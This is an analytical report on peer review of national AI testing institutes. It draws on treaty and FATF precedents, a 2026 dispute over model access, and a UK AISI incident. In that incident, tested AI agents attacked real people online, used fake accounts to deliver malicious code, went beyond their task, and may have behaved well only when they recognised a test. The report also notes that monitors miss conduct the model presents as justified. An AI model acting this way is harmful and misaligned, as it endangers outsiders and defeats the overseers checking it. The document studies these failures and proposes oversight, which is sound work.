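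Few governments objected to the rule for new reactors, but they disagreed about old ones. The United States and other countries with ageing plants argued that modern safety features would be too expensive or technically impossible to add, so they would have to close the plants. Most European governments supported the amendment. They had for years made plant owners upgrade, and the owners could afford it because they sold electricity in regulated markets with little competition. American regulators had relied on cheaper measures, which they said worked. Hibbs describes a real disagreement about how to make old reactors safer, as well as a conflict of interests.

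Reactor manufacturers also lobbied their governments, each to make sure that the new rule would not fail its own design or favour a competitor's. Westinghouse had designed its AP1000 reactor to hold a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian designs catch the core in a separate structure.

The parties debated the amendment for eight days at their review meeting in April 2014 without agreeing, and called a special conference in Vienna for February 2015. Opponents had almost ensured its defeat before the conference opened. Adoption required a two-thirds majority, and three-quarters of the parties then had to ratify the amendment, so 20 of the 77 parties could have kept it from taking effect by not ratifying it.

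The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. The declaration keeps the Swiss aims for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to report on how they apply it, so other governments can ask about it at review meetings. France's nuclear regulator had supported the amendment and considered the result a setback.

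A government can answer almost any question about an old reactor by saying an improvement was not practicable. But every government at the conference supported the declaration, while an amendment might have taken many years to get enough ratifications. Hibbs points out that a 2005 amendment to another nuclear treaty had still not taken effect ten years later.

The AI institutes have no treaty to amend, so they could tighten or weaken their standard much faster. They would face the same conflict over existing work, because an institute that has spent a year building a set of hacking tasks will oppose a rule that makes them worthless. The members could apply a strict rule to every test begun after an agreed date and give older tests two years to comply, since a test, unlike a reactor, is cheap enough to replace. Until then, institutes would have to state in each report where the older test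 falls short.

### Two disputed decisions by the FATF

Governments often call a FATF listing political. Pakistan has done so repeatedly, and its case shows how hard it is to distinguish a political motive from a wrong decision.

The United States and the United Kingdom, joined by France and Germany, proposed Pakistan for the FATF's grey list in February 2018. The FATF's rules let a member nominate a country over a specific risk, even without a bad evaluation. Pakistan's foreign minister announced that the members had failed to agree and had given the country three months. Within days, press reports citing unnamed officials said that China and the Gulf states had dropped their objections, leaving only Turkey opposed. The FATF listed Pakistan that June.

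Pakistani officials said that Washington was using the list to pressure their country over the war in Afghanistan. This is plausible, since the United States had suspended security aid to Pakistan a month before the nomination. But a government can raise a true complaint for a selfish reason. In 2019 the FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific published a full evaluation that rated Pakistan low in ten of the eleven areas of effectiveness and failed it on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The assessors included officials from China, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Their ratings would have easily met the current thresholds for a referral.

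A second dispute was over how long Pakistan stayed on the list. By June 2021, Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 actions in its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan based on the 2019 evaluation. A month later, Indian media reported that India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, had told colleagues in the governing party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan treated the remark as proof of what it had been saying.

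This remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because a politician speaking to party colleagues has reason to exaggerate and India was only one of almost 40 members. The FATF also had an ordinary reason to keep Pakistan on the list, since it expects a country to address its whole action plan and pass an on-site visit before it is removed. It removed Pakistan in October 2022, after such a visit. It is impossible to know whether the FATF would have removed a more popular country with one of the 27 actions unfinished.

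Campaigners made the opposite complaint about the United Arab Emirates, which the FATF listed in March 2022 and removed in February 2024. They said that a rich financial centre with powerful allies had been treated too leniently. Two months after the removal, the European Parliament blocked a proposal to take the country off the European Union's own list of high-risk countries. This shows that well-informed people disagreed with the FATF, but not that anyone had lobbied it successfully. The Parliament's members have political motives of their own, and they had not visited the country to check its reforms.

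In Pakistan's case, there is fairly good evidence that politics influenced the decision to examine the country and the timing of the examination, but much weaker evidence that it influenced the findings. Something similar could happen to an AI institute. If any member could demand a special review, an institute that had just published an embarrassing result about a powerful country's leading company might soon face one. The reviewers might find real faults, since most laboratories have some, while institutes with worse faults went unexamined.

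### Whether governments go easy on their allies

The best evidence on political pressure in reviews comes from human rights. In the Universal Periodic Review, the United Nations examines each member state every few years. Other states make recommendations, such as abolishing the death penalty, and the state under review publicly accepts each one or merely notes it. Thousands of these exchanges are on record, including which state made each recommendation, so researchers can compare how a government treats its friends with how it treats other states.

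*The Relational Politics of Shame* (Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, 2018) found that states review their strategic partners more leniently. It also found that a state is more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from another state.

The second result matters because partners tend to ask for easier things, which could by itself explain a higher rate of acceptance. The difference remained after Terman and Voeten controlled for the content of the recommendations. One explanation is that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility but has to take a friend's public criticism as sincere. Accepting a recommendation is easy, however, and the study does not show that governments carry out their partners' recommendations more often.

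In this review, diplomats speak for their governments, whereas testers visiting an AI safety institute would examine its logs. Technical evidence should reduce favouritism but probably wouldn't eliminate it. In 2018, many Commonwealth countries reportedly supported the United Kingdom's attempt to raise its FATF ratings, even though those ratings also rested on months of expert work.

A review team drawn entirely from allied countries would probably be too gentle, and a team with no allies might write an accurate report that the institute's government ignores. If four people reviewed the Japanese institute, one could come from a country with close ties to Japan. That person would be only one of four deciding the rating, and could present the worst findings to the Japanese government.

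### The dispute over access in September 2026

The most serious interference with an institute's work so far had nothing to do with rules or ratings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The US government temporarily restricts exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only |
| 9 September | The press reports that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 for testing |
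| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |
| 12 October | The British government says that UK AISI will keep its early access |

Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It did give the model to similar organizations in the United States. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced models.

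Two weeks later, it became public that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). A British official confirmed Politico's report. An unnamed senior American official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that the White House had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The request also seems to have covered the models released on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

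It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Some later accounts say it did, including *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). But Anthropic had withheld the model by 1 September, and the date of the request is not public. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. It may have acted on the request, or may have expected trouble after the export restrictions in June. An outside reviewer would have found it just as hard to establish who was responsible for the gap.

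In response, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes for a reversal, and the White House gave way. According to Butcher, the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

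Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the usual figure of 17 days for the interruption, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. UK AISI had already missed its chance to test Mythos 5.1 before the release on 1 September, nearly six weeks before the reversal.

### What a missing model does to a review

An institute that cannot obtain a model cannot fully check another institute's results on it. Suppose US CAISI had tested Mythos 5.1 and reported that it solved twelve of a hundred hacking tasks. If the Americans had agreed to share the transcripts, British reviewers could have recalculated the score. But without the model, they could not have tried better instructions or more attempts to find out whether it could solve forty.

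Delaying another institute's access to a model can have the same effect as refusing it. Suppose a company finishes a model 30 days before release, and the British institute needs 14 days to test it but must wait for the American tests to end. Both institutes can finish in time if the American tests take no more than 16 days. If they take 25, the British testers have five days and will either skip most of their work or publish after the release. The American government's policy therefore allows outside checking only if its own tests are short enough, and the White House did not announce a limit on how long they can take.

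With most models, reviewers could repeat part of the first institute's work once the public had access, though the released version may behave differently from the one the institute tested because the company may have changed its safeguards. Reviewers did not have this option with Mythos 5.1, because only approved partners could use it. Companies may restrict more models this way as abilities grow, which would make the models that most need a second opinion the hardest for reviewers to get.

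The order of testing also affects how independent the second result is. Testers who know that another institute scored twelve may stop looking when they reach thirteen. If a government insists on going first, the second institute should submit its score before reading the first institute's report, as in a proficiency test.

### The case for testing at home first

The White House's position is easier to defend than its critics in Britain allowed. A model that finds weaknesses in software can find them in American government systems, and officials who test it first can fix them before anyone else can exploit them. Each additional laboratory that holds the model is also another place where a spy could steal it or a test could get out of control.

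Britain has reason to understand this, because it uses AI in the same way. Narayan said on 12 October that two pilot projects had used advanced models to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, and set up a task force to protect government systems. If a British company developed such a model, British ministers would probably want those weak spots fixed before a foreign institute received it.

But this argument supports only a delay to repair models with dangerous hacking abilities, not an open-ended hold on every new model. The official's remark about American companies is a claim that a company's home country should decide who may examine its products, which is not a security argument. If every government took this position, each institute would test its own country's models and take the rest on trust, and members without a leading developer, such as Kenya, would have nothing to test before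 release.

The quick reversal is hard to interpret. The White House may have finished its urgent tests, decided the risk was smaller than it had thought, or received something in return. The dispute therefore doesn't show how the White House would respond if a British finding embarrassed an American company.

### How exposed the institutes are at home

An institute has to withstand pressure from its own government as well as from foreign ones, and none of the institutes described here has much formal protection. UK AISI is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its directors still sent the prime minister an unwelcome warning in November 2026. They said, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).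 Burnham read parts of the letter to members of parliament the next day and promised to publish it, according to a transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

This shows that the institute can speak frankly to the head of government. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the warning supported what Burnham wanted to do. He used the letter to introduce four principles for AI ahead of Britain's G20 presidency, including checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies. A prime minister who found the same letter inconvenient could have ignored it.

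US CAISI is more openly tied to national policy. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, set its tasks in June 2025. In February 2026 CAISI announced that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and for testing methods that meet the highest scientific standards. The announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), also says that American participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that the Network's agreed practices reflect much of CAISI's work.

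Other governments presumably pursue their interests in the Network too, and CAISI is unusual mainly for saying so. Advocacy is also normal when members negotiate a standard, but it becomes a problem when an American official helps review the French institute's test of an American model. Even if the official is fair, the French government can quote the announcement and reject the report.

The Network's change of name in December 2025 has led some to suspect that it is retreating from safety. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a turn towards rigorous, comparable testing and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. Politics may well have contributed, since the US government had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. But the change has an advantage for peer review, because governments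 that disagree about how safe a model has to be can often agree on whether its abilities were measured properly. A Network devoted to measurement could review the measurements and let each government decide how much risk is acceptable.

Developers can put pressure on an institute by refusing it access to their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that UK AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models. The committee named the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in the country's protection.

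The same committee then asked Anthropic for the full text of a report that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had published with parts blacked out. METR had used Anthropic's internal data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic declined on 4 December because the missing passages could help its competitors. The company's reply, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair answered the same day in Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

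Anthropic's concern is reasonable grounds for keeping the passages from the public, but weaker grounds for refusing a confidential reading. Peer reviewers of an AI institute could face the same refusal.

### What could protect a review

A separate secretariat would make it harder for one government to control the reviews. If the United Kingdom organized them as the Network's coordinator, a British minister could delay a critical report on UK AISI or cut the budget for producing it. The members could place the secretariat's staff in an existing international organization, as the FATF has done with the OECD and the parties to the CNS have done with the IAEA. They should also pay their contributions several years in advance, because a secretariat that needs new money every year will hesitate to offend its largest contributor.

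Reviewers need similar protection from their own ministries. Each could sign a promise to take no instructions from any government during the review, as staff of international organizations do. The promise would give reviewers a reason to refuse an instruction and make the instruction more embarrassing if it leaked, though it would not protect their careers from an angry minister.

A fixed schedule would deal with pressure over timing. If the members drew the order of reviews by lot and published it, nobody could single out an institute after an awkward result, and no institute could wait for a convenient year. The members would still need a way to call an extra review after a serious failure. They could require a request from four members whose countries do not all belong to the same alliance. Pakistan's nomination would not have met this requirement, because its four sponsors were all Western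 allies.

If a team writes a critical report on an institute such as UK AISI and the nine other members vote on it, the voting rules determine how many allies the institute needs to block the report.

| Rule | Votes needed to block or soften the report | Votes needed to keep an unfair criticism in it |
|---|---|---|
| The report needs the consent of all nine | 1 | 9 |
| The report needs six votes | 4 | 6 |
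| The report stands unless six members vote to change it | 6 | 4 |
| The report stands unless all nine agree to change it | 9 | 1 |

Australia, Canada and the United States are close British allies. If they voted together, they could block the report under the first rule. They would need one more vote under the second, three more under the third, and everybody's under the fourth. The fourth rule, which resembles the FATF's, protects reviewers best, but it lets a single hostile member preserve a mistake. The third seems the best choice for a body of ten. The reviewers could correct plain errors before the vote, so the members would rarely have to overrule them.

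Publishing dissent would help when a vote goes wrong. Besides the draft and final ratings, the report should include the original wording of any finding that the members softened and the number who voted for the change. This would take almost no effort, and if the members had agreed to it beforehand, a majority could not prevent it. It might make diplomats more careful about what they ask for. A reviewer who disagreed with the team could also add a short statement, unsigned if they feared trouble at home, although in a team of four the reviewed institute could probably guess who wrote it.

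None of these measures would have given UK AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1, and a British law might not have either. The committee observes that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before they sell it in Britain, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States.

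Access therefore depends on an agreement with the governments that host the developers. The members could accept that a host government may test a model first. In return, they could ask it to tell them whenever it asks a company to hold a model back, and to end the hold after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless it gives a specific reason to extend it. The American government would keep the time it needs to repair its systems, and the other members would know how long to wait and could plan their own tests.

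The United States might refuse such an agreement, or sign it and ignore it. It has stayed away from one joint exercise, and the other nine members have little leverage over it. They could still publish a single list of every result marked "not shown", naming the party that refused access. A company that wants to sell its model to foreign governments would then have a reason to ask Washington for a shorter hold.

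## The UK institute's 2026 incident as a test of outside review

UK AISI lost its early access to new models in September 2026 because of decisions made in Washington. Two months earlier, it had a failure of its own, and the response to that failure is probably the closest anyone has come to an outside review of an AI institute.

On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated computer network had also taken hostile or deceptive action against real people and organizations on the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person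 had prevented it.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but some agents with correct instructions also acted outside the permitted limits. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

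### Who examined the institute

UK AISI's own staff investigated first. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, reviewed them with automated scans and by hand, and published their findings on 4 August. They also searched older tests for similar conduct. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that they had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, supported the repairs that followed.

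The developers looked mainly at their own models and testing rules. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after UK AISI discovered it and a day before it became public (OpenAI, 2026). It promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, monitoring and incident reporting. The private testing firm Irregular had also just reported that a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, which gave OpenAI a second reason for the review. OpenAI also planned to bring national institutes, independent evaluators and other companies together to improve shared practices. Anthropic analysed the transcripts to find out why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

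That left the independent evaluator METR. In August, UK AISI said it intended to arrange a review by METR and that the two were still working out the scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own study of the incident, reports that by late October UK AISI was giving METR the transcripts and "relevant access". The scope does not seem to be public, and METR does not seem to have published any findings by early December, four months after the incident.

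METR had moved faster at OpenAI, where agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators spent six days on site without pay and published their account on 26 August. They found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Peer reviewers who rely on an institute's transcripts would therefore need another record, such as network traffic, to check them against.

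No other member of the Network appears to have taken part in examining UK AISI, though some had close working ties with it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a May agreement with the Australian institute on best practices in evaluation, and a joint assessment with US CAISI, published in July, of the model Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Staff at either institute could probably have understood the logs, but the Network had no procedure for sending them, and UK AISI itself was the Network's coordinator.

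### The August promises and the October account

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It promised that before resuming them it would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran, and rethink how it designed them, including extra checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, but that some work remained.

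The public evidence for these changes is the institute's own account. The NCSC's support makes that account more credible, but the NCSC helped with the work and belongs to the same government, so it was not an independent check. UK AISI does not appear to have asked anyone outside the British government to confirm the changes before it resumed testing. It may have had good reasons, since a long pause would have left new models untested, but a foreign government has little evidence for judging whether the new controls work.

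Outside reviewers could test the monitoring without waiting for another incident, but they would need to choose the test cases carefully. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors, which checks transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident. The monitor would have accepted the model's reasoning, which presented its actions as justified.

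UK AISI has since created 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether models would attack people or organizations outside the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in about 300 of 500 runs. Reviewers could draw 60 of these runs at random, mix them with harmless ones, and replay them through the live monitor. If the monitor caught all 60, they could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one in 20 runs of this kind. They would also have to count false alarms, because staff soon learn to ignore a monitor that often stops harmless runs. A good result would not prove that the monitor could catch a newer model that justifies its actions more convincingly.

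### Two analyses of the same transcripts

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones, and they discussed their findings as they worked. Peer reviewers would need this kind of arrangement, and Anthropic accepted it for one of its most restricted models. But Anthropic had more reason than usual to cooperate, because it wanted to study the transcripts too.

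Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task, while Järviniemi and colleagues concentrated on the worst one. They stopped the record just before a key step, added facts showing that the target was a real person, and let the model continue in a simulation. With enough added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly in separate trials, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every simulated run. They concluded that the model probably reasons towards whatever lets it finish the task.

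Both groups found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were better at recognizing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues were more sceptical of the training explanation. They found that Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so they would not confidently credit the improvement to training.

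Their own figures suggest that test recognition alone is unlikely to explain the result. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only one of 300 runs. If it was no better than Mythos 5 except that it always behaved when it recognized a test, it would have attacked in about 60% of the runs in which it did not recognize one. A single attack implies about two such runs, and almost certainly fewer than ten, so the model would have had to recognize the test at least 97% of the time. This is possible, since models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, but it is a strong assumption.

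Other results make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to training. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident, Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, although it inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had already begun. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an Anthropic simulation in which severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. That drop is proportionally far smaller than the one from 60% to 0.3% in UK AISI's scenarios, so the size of the improvement evidently depends heavily on the test.

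A reader with only one of these analyses could easily have been too confident in its conclusions. The disagreement also shows what evidence is missing. UK AISI lacks details of how Anthropic trained the models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that its training worked. An outsider who could see the training records and run new tests would be better placed than either to judge the disagreement.

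The groups had less reason to examine the institute's decisions. UK AISI acknowledged its own failures in August, and Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour had contributed. But UK AISI might still prefer readers to focus on the model's faults, and Anthropic might prefer them to focus on the open internet connection. A peer review would examine whether UK AISI should have noticed the danger earlier, which two interested parties cannot settle themselves.

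### How METR reviewed Anthropic

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report gives some idea of what an outsider can do with good access. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

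The last criticism matters more than it may seem. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that a risk is low, and that a developer's method gives a result of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low. If the method would also give that result 70% of the time when the risk was high, a reassuring report should raise the government's confidence only from 80% to 84%. If it would give that result only 10% of the time when the risk was high, confidence should rise to 97%. Both reports would have the same conclusion, so a reviewer who only agreed or disagreed with it would tell the government very little. Peer reviewers could follow METR and judge an institute's conclusion separately from the evidence for it.

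METR's access helped make this possible. Examples withheld from the public had led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR had worked on similar terms before. For its review of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received non-public evidence and a fuller text than the public did. When METR investigated Anthropic's own testing incidents, which were separate from UK AISI's, Anthropic agreed to wide access for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let its staff share confidential information.

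METR also has ways to show readers how much a company has influenced the result. When Anthropic planned to revise a section on automated research in its February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it discloses. Reviewers of an AI institute who read secret material could go further and state whether it made them more or less confident than the public evidence alone would. A foreign government could use that statement without seeing any transcripts.

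METR is still an imperfect substitute for peer review. It relies on companies for access to models, and one developer had given it free credits. It also has security problems. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker stole a key to public models in March and used about $600,000 worth of those credits over three weeks. Separately, a faulty public tool left some confidential model data open to anyone who found the bug. METR believes no attacker reached the data. It let several AI companies read this disclosure before publication and made minor wording changes at their request.

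None of this disqualifies METR from judging UK AISI's security, and its openness counts in its favour. But UK AISI chose its own reviewer, which a country under FATF review cannot do. METR is also examining how Anthropic's models behaved in both Anthropic's incidents and UK AISI's, so a mistake in its methods could affect both reviews. A review by officials from other institutes would depend less on one organization, though probably more on the British government's goodwill.

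### What a review in June 2026 could have found

If a peer review team had visited UK AISI in June, a month before the incident, it could have seen most of the weaknesses, but it is less certain that the team would have objected to them.

| Weakness | Could reviewers have seen it? | Would they have objected? |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Yes, in the test settings | Perhaps not, because many evaluators allowed it |
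| No live monitoring | Yes, by asking who watches a run | Probably, if they asked how long a problem could go unnoticed |
| Outdated risk judgement | Yes, from the date of the last decision | Probably, if they compared it with the models' progress |
| No instructions on how agents could use the internet | Yes, in the prompts | Probably not, because few people thought such rules necessary |
| Misconfigured tasks | Perhaps not, since one of the two simulated networks was new | Yes, if they found that nobody checked whether tasks were solvable |

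UK AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in testing advanced models. Reviewers from institutes that did the same might have considered it normal. A network security engineer from outside AI testing would have been more likely to ask why a program designed to attack computers had an open connection to other people's machines. UK AISI also says that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. If that was true in June, reviewers could have asked why its hacking tests were the exception, even without knowing what other institutes did.

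Outside reviewers would have had some standards to use. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, warned that tests without adequate safeguards could endanger critical systems, and recommended isolated environments that limit a model's access to the outside. RUSI (2026) had consulted 39 experts on the risks of giving outside evaluators access to models, and proposed ways to reduce them. The Network's best-practice document came out in July, too late to help. The Australian government has since published *Securing AI testing environments*, which reviewers could use today.

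The outdated risk judgement would have been the easiest weakness to prove. By the end of May, UK AISI had reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that a second model had completed one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. In April, it found that an agent inside one of its test environments could identify the institute by name and work out who was operating it. Reviewers could have compared the dates of these findings with the date managers last approved open internet access. If the approval was older, they could have asked for a new decision without predicting what any model would do.

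Reviewers could hardly have predicted the conduct itself. Mythos 5 came into use only in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose their own incidents until July. UK AISI called the behaviour new and more severe than it had expected. A reviewer who had called it a serious possibility in June might have struggled to persuade the rest of the team.

Even a correct finding could have come too late. Under the FATF's timetable, members would have discussed a report on a June visit no earlier than December, but the agents went out of bounds on 25 July. Laboratory reviews therefore need a faster way to report urgent faults. The review team could give the director a written warning before leaving and ask for a reply within, say, two weeks. With such a warning, UK AISI could have restricted internet access in early July, or recorded its reasons for leaving it open.
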